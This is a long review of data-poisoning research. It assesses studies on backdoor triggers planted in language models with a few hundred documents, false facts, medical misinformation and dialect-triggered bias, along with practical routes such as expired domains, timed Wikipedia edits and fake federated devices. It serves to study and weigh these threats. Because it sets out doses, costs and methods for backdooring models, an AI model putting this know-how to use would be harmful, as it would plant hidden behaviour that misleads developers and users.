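Both studies made COMPAS easier to classify before poisoning it. They trained a model on the whole dataset, removed the 40% of records that it fitted worst, and gave these hard cases to the attacker. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, this raised the clean accuracy of logistic regression from 66.6% to 94%, so poisoning could lower it much further.

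The filtering also reduced the share of Black defendants with favourable labels, the group that the attack exploits, from about 17% of the records to 7.2%. Most of the attacker's supposedly ordinary records (2,112 of the 2,639 available) were hard cases, but neither the clean training set nor the test set contained any hard cases. A real developer's data would include them from the start.

Chang and colleagues report the same patterns on Adult, where they removed only 10% of the records, so the filtering doesn't explain the whole effect. The COMPAS figures are still a poor guide to the size of the effect on unfiltered data.

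### Small groups and noisy gaps

Five of these studies used COMPAS, four used Adult and two used German Credit, so matching findings often come from data on the same people. All three datasets are tables of personal records with a yes-or-no outcome. The main evidence from images concerns subpopulations rather than decisions about social groups.

The test sets are also small. Chan and Tong's split of German Credit leaves about 200 people for testing, roughly 64 in one group and 136 in the other. A model that approved people by coin toss would still have an average parity gap of about 6 points on such a test set, because the gap is an absolute value and chance differences in opposite directions don't cancel out.

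The equal-opportunity gap is even noisier because it depends only on people with favourable labels. The filtered COMPAS test set has 528 people, of whom about 38 are Black defendants with favourable labels, so one changed decision moves that group's true-positive rate by 2.6 points. A rise in the gap from 7 to 53 points is far larger than this noise, but a rise from 10.8 to 12.6, averaged over five runs, could easily be chance.

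Measuring a parity gap to within about 5 points requires roughly 800 people from each group. If one group makes up 10% of the population, a representative test set must contain about 8,000 people.

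## Language models: general quality, false facts and biased answers

Developers train large language models in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in billions or trillions of tokens of text, much of it from the web. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of examples chosen for some purpose. To turn a pretrained model into a chatbot, developers usually fine-tune it on example conversations (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT) and then on pairs of answers, one marked as better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common way of training on such pairs. Post-training means all training after pretraining.

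An attacker can put text on the web and hope that it ends up in the pretraining data, but the planted behaviour reaches users only if it survives post-training. Fine-tuning data is harder to tamper with, but less training follows that could remove the planted behaviour.

Researchers have measured three effects of data poisoning on language models: lower general quality, false facts and biased answers. An amount of poisoned data that causes one of these effects may cause no visible change in another.

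### Quality on ordinary text

The clearest measurements of general damage come from fairly large doses of poisoned data. Halder and colleagues used doses of up to a few percent of the pretraining tokens and fitted a power law to the resulting rise in perplexity on clean text.

Researchers have found little or no effect at lower doses. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained OLMo models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% (100 million) were poisoned. They found no significant differences between poisoned and clean models on general benchmarks.

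These benchmarks could have missed a small effect. The models were trained on only about 5% of the usual OLMo training data, and the clean ones averaged between 47% and 51% over eight benchmarks. On WinoGrande, where guessing scores 50%, the clean models scored between 50% and 55%, so their scores had little room to fall. They had more room on SciQ, a set of science questions, where they scored 75% to 82%.

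Fine-tuning can lower benchmark scores even without poisoned data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chatbot with 8 billion parameters, on 1,000 examples, with 100 of them poisoned in one version.

| Benchmark | Before fine-tuning | After clean fine-tuning | After poisoned fine-tuning |
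|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy | 95% | 50% | 75% |
| ARC Challenge | 84% | 41% | 54% |
| PIQA | 76% | 58% | 69% |

The middle column shows that the clean examples caused more of the 20-point drop on ARC Easy than the poison did. Part of the reason is that the fine-tuning data contained only free-form answers, and the models then had trouble answering multiple-choice questions with a letter. The test used 100 questions per benchmark and one model per condition, which is too small to confirm or rule out a small effect of the poison.

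### The experiment with 250 documents

Souly and colleagues also ran the largest pretraining experiment on poisoning up to that time. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double that amount. They trained each configuration with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents at random positions, using three random seeds for each combination, for 72 models in all.

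Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input. To measure success, the researchers compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger on 300 test prompts, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

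With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 documents the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the attack had required a fixed share of the data, poisoning the largest model would have taken about 5,400 documents.

#### Why the number matters more than the share

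Clean documents don't contain the trigger, so training on them does almost nothing to weaken the model's response to it. Nearly all the training examples with the trigger are poisoned, however much clean text the developer adds. In the attacks on subpopulations, the poison had to outweigh clean examples that the model represented as similar, but with a rare trigger there are hardly any such examples. Souly and colleagues did not test this explanation. They point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could also offset the dilution of the poison.

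To test whether the share of poisoned data mattered in other settings, the researchers resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a half-trained checkpoint and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. At poison shares from 0.1% to 5%, success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Packing many of them into the same batch made each one less effective, possibly because the model was then updated on poisoned data fewer times.

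Fine-tuning gave a similar result. When they taught GPT-3.5-turbo the same switch to German through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. With n for the size of the training set and β for the number of poisoned examples, they fitted the formula

success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

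Under this formula, a training set 100 times larger requires only about 17% more poisoned examples for an 80% success rate. As printed, the formula gives 32 to 37 poisoned examples, well below the measured range, perhaps because 0.9 is rounded. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit about as well. The learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update, made a much larger difference than the amount of clean data. Raising it 16-fold cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20.

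Clean data can even help an attack. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), the poisoned examples were answers to prompts that began with the user name Michael, and the clean examples were answers to prompts with other names or no name. The researchers kept only answers that were lists of integers, so no training example contained a German word. Still, adding clean examples made the trained model reply in German more often. Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, gave no German replies when it trained on the poisoned examples alone for the same number of steps as on the mixture. With twenty times as many poisoned examples and no clean data, at most 4% of replies contained German.

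With the training set fixed at 30,000 examples, the rate of German replies did not rise steadily with the number or share of poisoned examples. This result doesn't contradict the simpler experiments with gibberish and language switching, because the attack is unusual in that its poisoned examples never show the behaviour they cause.

### Can 250 documents ruin any model?

The 2025 result is easy to shorten to "250 documents can ruin any model". That conclusion needs five premises:

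1. 250 poisoned documents reliably change a model's behaviour.
2. The change makes the model worse in ordinary use.
3. Other harmful behaviours are as easy to plant as gibberish.
4. Models with more than 13 billion parameters respond in the same way.
5. The change survives later training.

There is good evidence that the change is reliable, because it appeared at all four sizes, with three seeds each, and at roughly the same stage of training.

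Souly and colleagues judged the attack by what the model wrote after the trigger. Without the trigger, its output stayed coherent. They also tested a Pythia model that had trained on five batches of 1,024 poisoned examples each, far more than 250, and then on clean data. Its scores on eight benchmarks differed from the original model's by between −1.0 and +0.6 points, and the average change was almost zero.

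Backdoors leave accuracy intact because the model can fit the clean and poisoned training examples at once. It can continue ordinary text normally and produce gibberish after the trigger, and learning one behavior does not raise its loss on the other kind of input. An indiscriminate attack has to make the model wrong on inputs for which the clean data supplies right answers, so training on the clean data counteracts the attack.

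Producing gibberish is also much simpler than complying with a harmful request, which requires a coherent and relevant answer. Zhang and colleagues used 100 million poisoned tokens, about 240 times as many as in the 250 documents, to try to plant a trigger that would make chatbots comply with harmful requests. After safety training, the poisoned models were not measurably less safe than clean ones, although the trigger did make their answers incoherent. The models may have been too weak to learn the full behaviour, so a better-trained model could be easier to attack in this way.

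The flat trend from 600 million to 13 billion parameters is a reason to expect similar results in larger models, but this is an extrapolation. The evidence on later training is mixed.

### Clean training afterwards

Further pretraining on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor in Pythia. Souly and colleagues trained three poisoned versions for at least 1,700 more steps, and the backdoor faded at a different speed in each, with no clear pattern. In another run, they added poison just before the end of pretraining and finished the schedule with clean data. The backdoor's success rate fell quickly at first and then more slowly, and the backdoor was still partly effective at the end. The clean training also stopped phrases that merely resembled the trigger from activating the backdoor, which would make a backdoor planted early in pretraining harder to find.

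Clean fine-tuning did more. When the poison came at the start of fine-tuning, the Llama model's backdoor had almost disappeared after 100,000 clean examples. (The paper equates this with 32,000 steps, but at its batch size of 32 it would be about 3,100.)

The researchers also simulated safety training by fine-tuning poisoned models on German questions with English answers. In GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 examples reduced the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. In Pythia, 2,000 examples reduced it almost to zero. However, these examples directly discourage German answers, and a developer who didn't know what the attacker had planted could not choose examples that target the backdoor so well.

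Zhang and colleagues found a much more persistent effect. After SFT and DPO, their models still responded to a trigger with gibberish in up to 100% of cases at a dose of 0.1%. The effect persisted at 0.001%, but not clearly at 0.0001%. One possible reason for the greater persistence is that they wrote their poison as conversations, to make it more effective in a finished chatbot, while the 250 documents imitated ordinary web text.

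The doses in the two pretraining studies are closer in tokens than in percentages. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 0.001% of the training data was a million tokens and 0.0001% was 100,000. In the 2025 experiment, the attack failed with 100 documents (about 168,000 tokens) and succeeded with 250 (420,000 tokens). Both studies are therefore consistent with a threshold of a few hundred thousand tokens, although one tested the model before post-training and the other after it.

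Later papers sometimes overstate what the 2025 experiment by Souly and colleagues showed. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), a study of whether pretraining poison can make an AI agent take harmful actions, cites the experiment as evidence that planted behaviours survive supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation. But Souly and colleagues write that they did not test whether the backdoor persists through realistic post-training, and their simulated post-training mostly removed it.

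### False facts

A model poisoned with false facts can repeat them without a trigger, so anyone who asks about the subject may get the wrong answer, including users who have had no contact with the attacker.

Zhang and colleagues chose 50 factual comparisons, such as which of two mountains is taller, and planted the wrong answer to each. They also planted a preference in 50 comparisons between competing products. The poison was a set of short conversations in which the assistant always gave the attacker's answer. The researchers wrote 50 questions for each comparison, used 40 in the poison and kept 10 for testing.

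After SFT and DPO, the researchers gave each model a test question and compared the probabilities of two prepared answers, one favouring the attacker's choice and one opposing it. Poisoned models assigned a higher probability to the attacker's answer more often than clean models did, for both facts and products. The researchers reported the size of the shift only in charts. An attack that made models repeat private prompts worked better on larger models, but the researchers saw no clear effect of model size on the other attacks.

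The test covers new wordings of the planted comparisons but no new subjects. It also compares two prepared answers, so it doesn't measure how often a model would write the false one by itself, although the paper includes an example of a 7-billion-parameter model doing so.

The 0.1% dose was split across 100 comparisons, so each received about 0.001% of the training data, or a million tokens. With only 4,000 different training questions, each question must have appeared roughly 500 times if a conversation was about 50 tokens long. Removing duplicate text might therefore catch much of this poison unless the attacker varied it more.

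#### Medical misinformation

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber and colleagues at NYU Langone, an academic medical centre in New York, studied the risks of training medical models indiscriminately on web text. They planted false medical information in a popular training dataset and examined whether the resulting models could endanger patients, according to a 2025 US government summary of the same title by AHRQ.

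The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that when misinformation made up 0.001% of the training data, harmful answers to adversarial prompts increased by 4.8%, while performance on standard language benchmarks did not change. The 4.8% could be percentage points or a relative increase, which would be smaller. The figure also does not measure the risk to a typical user, because adversarial prompts are not a sample of ordinary patients' questions.

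Benchmarks may have missed the change because few of their questions concerned the subject of the false claims. If a medical benchmark has 1,000 questions and five concern that subject, getting all five wrong instead of right lowers the score by only half a percentage point. To find such damage, the developer has to test the model on the affected subject, but may not know what that subject is.

Alber and colleagues also built a filter that checks a model's answers against a database of medical relationships. According to the review, it caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful. (The review gives the combined score, called F1, as 85.7%, but these two figures imply 86.3%, so one of the three is probably slightly wrong.)

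The rule that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data may not hold for false facts. Clean documents about a well-known mountain give its real height and counteract the poison, while no clean document contradicts an arbitrary trigger. An attacker might therefore need more poison for a well-documented fact than for an obscure one. Zhang and colleagues varied the amount of poison only in their gibberish attack, so their results don't show whether this is true.

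### Biased answers

Planting a preference for a brand is the same kind of attack as planting a fact, except that there may be no correct answer. In the product half of the 2024 experiment, the researchers picked the favoured company at random from each pair, so information in the clean data about which product was better can't alone explain the shift towards that company.

The evidence on politics is more indirect. According to Souly and colleagues, Wan and colleagues (2023) used about 100 poisoned fine-tuning examples to give chosen phrases, including Joe Biden's name, a negative association. PoisonBench, a set of tests by Fu and colleagues (2024), covers attacks on preference data that make a model mention a particular brand or political figure. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) report in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* that the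 effect in PoisonBench grew with the amount of poisoned data and that models often responded to variations of the trigger. Neither experiment measured whether a model favoured one side in ordinary political questions, and a model can mention a politician more often without favouring them.

#### Dialect as a trigger

Abbas and colleagues used a dialect, African American Vernacular English (AAVE), as the trigger. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 chatbots with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on Dolly, a public set of instructions and answers, to which they added AAVE prompts paired with toxic answers based on ten racist stereotypes. People who write in AAVE would supply the trigger without the attacker's involvement.

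The test used AAVE prompts and their translations into Standard American English. Detoxify, an automatic classifier, scored the toxicity of the answers. The table gives the scores, apparently on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Poison share | 1B model, AAVE | 1B model, standard | 3B model, AAVE | 3B model, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 0% | 0.60 | 0.30 | 5.30 | 0.80 |
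| 4 | about 4,000 | 0.1% | 1.01 | 0.04 | 1.75 | 1.66 |
| 40 | about 4,000 | 1% | 7.99 | 1.79 | 3.42 | 1.21 |
| 200 | about 4,000 | 5% | 23.84 | 11.50 | 35.07 | 4.47 |
| 50 | 15,000 | 0.33% | 0.96 | 0.61 | 16.58 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 15,000 | 0.66% | 4.36 | 0.56 | 1.45 | 0.49 |
| 200 | 15,000 | 1.31% | 66.10 | 7.40 | 2.43 | 1.82 |

The 5% dose made answers to AAVE prompts much more toxic in both models, but the other results are erratic. Four of the six poisoned versions of the larger model had lower toxicity scores on AAVE prompts than the clean version. With more clean data, the same 200 poisoned examples did more damage to the smaller model but far less to the larger one. Each condition has only one score and no error bars, so much of this variation could be chance.

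Abbas and colleagues conclude that larger models are more vulnerable, but the larger model had the higher AAVE score at only three of the six doses. They also describe answers to standard English as largely unaffected, yet at the 5% dose the smaller model's score rose about 40-fold for both dialects. The poison still affected AAVE prompts more in absolute terms, widening the gap between the dialects from 0.3 to 12.3 points.

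#### A model as judge

Detoxify mainly detects offensive language, so it can miss stereotypes that are politely worded. Abbas and colleagues therefore also asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to say which of the ten stereotypes each answer reflected and to rate its bias from 1 to 5. For the larger Llama model at the 5% dose, GPT-4o found stereotypes in 72% of the answers to AAVE prompts, with a bias score of 3.6.

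At low doses, these ratings are hard to interpret. For two other models, Qwen and Mistral, GPT-4o found stereotypes in 34% and 36% of the answers after only four poisoned examples. The published tables have no figures for clean versions of these models, so GPT-4o might have found nearly as many without any poison. Its instructions also listed the stereotypes and asked specifically about bias towards Black people, which may have made it more likely to report them.

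All the published percentages are even numbers, as they would be if each came from 50 answers. A rate of 36% from 50 answers would have a standard error of about 7 points. Qwen's rates ranged only from 32% to 42% across the six doses, so they are not evidence of a trend.

Abbas and colleagues also report that poisoned models produced racial slurs that were not in the poisoned examples, on prompts that clean models refused. They attribute this to weakened safeguards. But they cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on harmless data removed safeguards, so a fair test needs a model fine-tuned on the same clean examples alone. The paper describes its clean models as pretrained in one place and lists 4,000 clean training examples for them in another, so it is unclear whether they provide that comparison. The experiment also did not pair the same toxic answers with standard English prompts, which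 would have shown how much of the effect depended on dialect.

### Comparing the results

| Source | Dose | What the researchers measured | Result | Main limit of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halder and colleagues | Up to a few percent of pretraining tokens | Perplexity on ordinary text | Rose with the dose | All the poison contained a trigger |
| Souly and colleagues | 250 documents (0.00016% to 0.0035% of tokens) | Gibberish after a trigger | Perplexity rose by more than 200 | No realistic post-training |
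| Zhang and colleagues | 0.001% of pretraining tokens | Gibberish after a trigger | Survived SFT and DPO | Weak models |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.1% of pretraining tokens, over 100 comparisons | Preference for the attacker's answer | Consistent shift | Compared two prepared answers |
| Alber and colleagues | 0.001% of training data | Harmful answers to adversarial prompts | Up 4.8% | Prompts chosen to provoke harm |
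| Abbas and colleagues | 0.1% to 5% of fine-tuning examples | Toxicity and stereotypes | Higher at 5%, erratic below | No error bars |

None of these results can be converted into an accuracy drop like those measured for classifiers. A backdoor's effect on accuracy depends on how often the trigger occurs in the test data. If one prompt in 1,000 contains the trigger and the model answers all such prompts with gibberish, accuracy falls by at most 0.1 percentage points.

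Measured accuracy after poisoning with false facts depends on how many test questions concern the planted claims. Toxicity scores and brand preferences don't measure accuracy, because they have no right answers. Perplexity can be measured on ordinary text, but like loss, it can rise without changing a model's answers.

The same percentage of poisoned data can also mean very different amounts. In the dialect experiment, 1% of the fine-tuning data was 40 short examples, while 1% of the pretraining data for the largest model in the 250-document experiment would have been 2.6 billion tokens.

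## What attackers can do outside the laboratory

In nearly all the experiments above, researchers put the poison into the training set themselves. Many also let the attacker see the clean data and know the training procedure, and assumed that the developer would use the trained model without checking it. A real attacker has to get the poison into the data. The poison must then survive filtering and the removal of duplicates, and the damaged model must pass any test the developer runs before release.

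### Buying a place in a web dataset

Large image datasets are often lists of web addresses with captions, because storage costs, privacy and copyright discourage maintainers from distributing the pictures. Each developer downloads the pictures later. If a domain has expired in the meantime, anyone can buy it and serve a different picture at the old address.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, checked ten web-scale datasets for domains that had expired and were for sale. For $60, they could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures. They bought six domains per dataset to see whether anyone still downloaded the datasets, and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They did not poison any data, because their server returned an error message instead of a picture.

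The table compares what $1,000 would buy with the number of pictures in a 3% dose, the dose used most often in the accuracy experiments.

| Dataset | Pictures | Share on expired domains | Share for $1,000 (at least) | Pictures for $1,000 | Pictures in a 3% dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 230,000 | 70 million |
| COYO-700M | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 750,000 | 22 million |
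| LAION-400M | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 200,000 | 12 million |
| Conceptual 12M | 12 million | 1.19% | 0.12% | 14,000 | 360,000 |
| FaceScrub | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 610 | 3,000 |

(The shares for $1,000 are approximate. Carlini and colleagues give a range of 0.02% to 0.79% in their text, which doesn't match their table.)

For LAION-400M, a 3% dose is about 60 times what $1,000 buys. Even a larger budget could not reach 3%, because all the expired domains together held only 0.71% of the pictures, and some were not for sale. Of the datasets in the table, only FaceScrub, a small, old collection of faces, had enough pictures on expired domains for a 3% dose.

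A targeted attack requires much less poisoned data. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model that matches pictures with text. The model then misclassified a chosen picture as intended 60% of the time. In a second test, the poisoned data made a safety filter flag a harmless picture as obscene more than 90% of the time.

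The assumption that the attacker can see the clean data holds here, since the lists are public. The attacker can't change the captions, but putting the wrong picture under a caption has much the same effect as flipping a label. Neural networks lost very little accuracy to flipped labels at 3% poisoning. Optimised poison does more damage, but it has to be an ordinary image file, which rules out the impossible pixel values that caused some of the largest accuracy drops on handwritten digits.

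Developers can block the attack by checking hashes, short fingerprints that change if even one byte of a file changes. The maintainers of six datasets added hashes after Carlini and colleagues warned them. But the check can discard a lot of data. Of the 3.3 million pictures in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original files. A strict check would therefore discard 62% of the pictures still online, probably mostly because websites had resized or re-encoded them.

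### Editing Wikipedia at the right moment

Many language models train on Wikipedia, which publishes a copy of its English articles twice a month. The copying program goes through the articles in a fixed order, so an attacker can predict, usually to within about half an hour, when it will reach a given article, and insert false text just before then. Editors revert most vandalism quickly, but the false text stays in the copy even if an editor removes it from the website minutes later.

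Carlini and colleagues used past editing records to estimate that 6.5% of such edits would end up in the copy. They describe this as the ability to poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia, but an attacker would have to edit every article, and they expect bans and editing limits to prevent anything close to that. The estimate is more useful for judging small attacks. At that rate, an attacker would need about 3,850 edits to get 250 poisoned documents into the copy, the number that planted a gibberish trigger in the 2025 language-model experiment. An attacker who chose rarely visited articles or tried repeatedly might need fewer. The estimated success rate was higher than in English for 22 of the 35 other languages studied, and it reached 25.3% in one.

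The share of training data that an attacker can poison through Wikipedia depends on how much of the data comes from Wikipedia. English Wikipedia made up 1.5% of the Pile, a large public text collection, so an attacker who replaced the whole text of 6.5% of Wikipedia articles would poison about 0.1% of the Pile. At that level, Zhang and colleagues found no significant change in language models' scores on general benchmarks. The same attack would have poisoned about 5% of the training text for BERT, an older model that got more than 75% of its text from Wikipedia.

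Wikipedia could hold each copy for a day and apply corrections from trusted editors before publishing it. Carlini and colleagues estimate that this would remove 90% of malicious edits, compared with 50% after five minutes.

### Training across many devices

Federated learning trains a shared model on data that stays on users' devices. Google uses it for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard. In each round, a server sends the current model to a sample of devices. Each device trains the model on its own data and returns the resulting change in the parameters, called an update. The server then averages the updates.

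An attacker can tamper with the data on some devices, which is data poisoning, or take control of the devices and send invented updates, which researchers call model poisoning. Model poisoning is more powerful because an invented update doesn't have to be one that any training data could produce.

Earlier studies had reported severe damage from both tampered data and invented updates. In *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues found much smaller effects under conditions they considered realistic. The results differed because earlier work had assumed that attackers controlled 20% to 50% of devices, while Shejwalkar and colleagues put the practical limit at 0.1% for tampering with data and 0.01% for invented updates. Gboard has about a billion installations, so even 0.01% would be 100,000 phones. At the paper's figure of $25 for a cheap phone, buying that many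 would cost $2.5 million, not counting the cost of breaking into them and keeping them running.

The share of devices an attacker controls matters so much because the server uses only a few devices at a time. If it samples 50 per round and the attacker controls 20% of all devices, each round includes about ten poisoned updates. If the attacker controls 0.1%, about 95% of rounds include none, and the model can recover between attacks.

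The table shows accuracy in their simulations when the server simply averaged the updates.

| Task | Clean accuracy | Tampered data on 0.1% of devices | Invented updates from 0.01% of devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The figures for FEMNIST are unreliable because the table implies accuracy drops of 2 points for tampered data and 10 for invented updates, while Shejwalkar and colleagues elsewhere give about 5 and 2. The results for tampered data still support their conclusion that it does little harm at realistic doses. Their conclusion about invented updates depends more on defences, since the table shows losses of 9 or 10 points on two of the three tasks when there were none. When the server shrank unusually large updates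 before averaging, no attack within the practical limits lowered accuracy by more than about 1 point.

It is not clear how many real systems use this defence. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists nine federated-learning platforms from industry, seven of which offer no security guarantee against poisoning. Most do support differential privacy, which usually limits the size of each update, so some deployments may get similar protection from that.

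#### Fake devices

Shejwalkar and colleagues also assume that the service keeps out fake accounts. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, reject this assumption. They point out that an attacker can imitate phones with software on a laptop instead of breaking into real ones. In their attack, the fake devices push the model in the same random direction in every round, so that small changes that get past a defence add up. The attack raised the error rate by 15.84 to 90.67 points across five datasets and nine ways of combining updates.

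These results came from an experiment with 240 fake devices and 1,200 real ones. At the same ratio, a system with a billion real phones would have 200 million fake ones. The experiment shows what happens if fraud controls fail on that scale, but it doesn't show that 0.1% of devices can do serious damage.

Newer simulations leave the same gap. In *XFED* (2026), an attack on 10,000 simulated devices lowered accuracy by about 22 points when 5% were malicious and by about 73 when 20% were, under one defence. Even 5% is 50 times the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues set for data poisoning and 500 times their limit for invented updates. *BadSampler* (2024) describes an attack tested within their practical ranges, so some researchers accept those limits and still consider the threat serious.

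Chen and colleagues re-ran well-known attacks under more realistic conditions and found that idealised tests often overstate the risk. Several attacks that had looked consistently strong became unstable or worked on only some datasets. One reason is that many attacks need several malicious devices in the same round. If each round samples ten of 100 devices, Chen and colleagues calculate that an attacker would have to control 71 of the 100 to be 99% sure of having at least four in a round.

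All of these studies are simulations, so they can't settle the main disagreement, which is about how many devices an attacker could bring into a real service. That number depends on the service's fraud controls.

### Spam filters

Vendors of spam filters were already arguing in the early 2000s about whether poisoning worked. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) noticed that their opinions matched the type of filter they sold. Makers of Bayesian filters, which estimate from past mail how strongly each word indicates spam, said poisoning didn't work, while two companies selling other kinds of filter said it did.

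The term "Bayesian poisoning" also caused confusion because it included adding innocent words to a spam message to get that one message through, which changes the input but not the training data. Most of Graham-Cumming's tests in 2004 were of this kind, and only 0.04% of spam padded with random words got past his filter.

In 2006, he tried a real training attack. He sent a filter thousands of spam messages, each containing one random eight-letter word. The filter learned from every message it received, and the new spam lowered the spam probability of every word the filter had already learned. After 341,700 of these messages, the share of real spam it caught had fallen from 99.80% to just under 97%.

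The attack used about 34 poisoned messages for each of the 10,075 real messages in the test mail. It got 101 spam messages delivered, or one for roughly every 3,400 poisoned messages. Graham-Cumming concluded that poisoning was "real, but either impractical or defeatable". A developer could stop this version of the attack by deleting rare words from the filter's records.

The dictionary attack that Nelson and colleagues published two years later was far more efficient, blocking 36% of legitimate mail when 1% of the training messages were poisoned. It relied on the filter's owner not checking new training messages. Nelson and colleagues also tested a check that trains small filters with and without each new message and rejects the message if it makes the filter much worse at recognising legitimate mail. In a preliminary experiment, the check caught every dictionary attack email and wrongly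 rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It failed against the attack on one chosen email, because blocking a single future message has little effect on the mail used for the check.

Neither study measured damage to a filter in everyday use. Graham-Cumming replayed his own mail through a test filter, and Nelson and colleagues used a public archive of 92,189 emails. There is some evidence that spammers tried such tricks. Process Software, which sold a Bayesian filter, said the tricks appeared very frequently in spam but had little if any success. The company had an interest in saying so and gave no measurement to support the statement.

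### Artists' tools and reported incidents

Some poisoning tools are meant for people who object to their work being used as training data. *Nightshade* (2023) presents an attack that corrupts the pictures image generators produce for particular prompts. The researchers hope that such tools will encourage developers to negotiate licences for training data. Their experiments show that the attack is feasible, but not that artists' uploads have damaged a generator in public use. Testing that would require comparing a generator's pictures for the affected prompts before and after it trained on altered images.

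In April 2026, the Institute for National Security Studies, an Israeli research institute, published a memorandum on data poisoning. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, writes that the threat is no longer hypothetical and presents four prominent real-world cases:

| Case | What happened | Measured effect on a deployed model |
|---|---|---|
| Tay (2016) | Users' messages quickly changed the behaviour of a Microsoft chatbot | Visible change in behaviour, but no figure for accuracy or bias |
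| Wikipedia and LAION (2023) | Carlini and colleagues showed that attackers could tamper with training data | None, because they altered no data |
| Pravda Network (2014–2025) | A Russian-linked network placed manipulated content on the open web, including Wikipedia | None given |
| Warfarin (2018) | A research study poisoned data for a medical model | None, because it was a research study |

Only Tay and the Pravda Network involved outsiders manipulating material that a real system used or might use. Tay is the clearer case because the public chatbot changed obviously. The memorandum's summary says only that the Pravda Network's content may later enter training data or reach users through retrieval, where a model looks up documents while answering. Retrieval can spread false claims without changing the model, so a chatbot's repeating one does not prove data poisoning. To show that training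 was responsible, a researcher would at least have to switch off retrieval and compare the answers with those of a model trained without the network's pages.

### Why measured cases are scarce

Attacks may be rare. Carlini and colleagues searched two image datasets for domains that had changed both owner and pictures. In the smaller one, of about 3 million pictures, they found a single domain that fit the expected pattern, and it belonged to a speculator showing advertisements. They found nothing malicious in LAION-400M. Criminals may also have better options. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that someone who controls many phones could make money from bank fraud or ransomware instead. Where attacks happen, they may have little effect, as the spam experiments of 2006 suggest.

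Attacks may also go unnoticed. About 183 million pictures in LAION-400M had changed by August 2022, nearly all presumably for innocent reasons. The researchers examined only a few thousand of the 4.2 million domains with changed pictures, so they could easily have missed a small attack. A company may also fail to notice that its own model has been poisoned. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that if poisoning lowers a model's accuracy from 85% to 80%, a company that has never seen the higher figure will assume 80% is the best available. Even a company that discovers an attack may prefer not to disclose it.

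This second explanation is more plausible for small or targeted damage than for large, general losses of accuracy. Customers would soon complain about a filter that blocked a third of their legitimate mail, but small losses of accuracy, backdoors, false facts and errors confined to a small group are much easier to miss. The absence of reports is therefore weaker evidence against these kinds of damage.

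Researchers could help separate the explanations by repeating the search for altered pictures across whole datasets instead of a sample, which would show how often people attempt this attack. To measure the effect, a developer that found suspicious data would need to train the same model with and without it and compare the two on test data from a trusted source, with separate results for the groups and subjects most likely to be affected. If attacks were common but ineffective, the search would find many attempts and the two models would perform alike.

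Full retraining is too expensive for the largest models, so developers might have to use smaller ones. They could also publish the results of routine checks, including those that find nothing. Ten reported attacks could come from checks of a dozen datasets or a million, so readers can't tell how common attacks are without knowing how many checks were made.

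## Checking a reported accuracy drop

In *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models*, Kure, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) reported that altering about 5% of labels lowered an image classifier's accuracy by 27.2 percentage points and an insurance-fraud detector's by 22.7 points. Mindgard, a company that sells security testing for AI systems, gives the drops as "up to 27%" and 22% in its blog post *Data Poisoning in Machine Learning*, without describing the attack or saying how much data was altered. Two sentences earlier, the post mentions that 0.1% of malicious data can be enough to poison a model. A reader could easily conclude that 0.1% caused the 27% drop, although the share altered in the experiment was about 50 times larger.

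Both drops are hard to reconcile with other figures in the original paper. Anyone can check this by turning the percentages into counts.

### The image result

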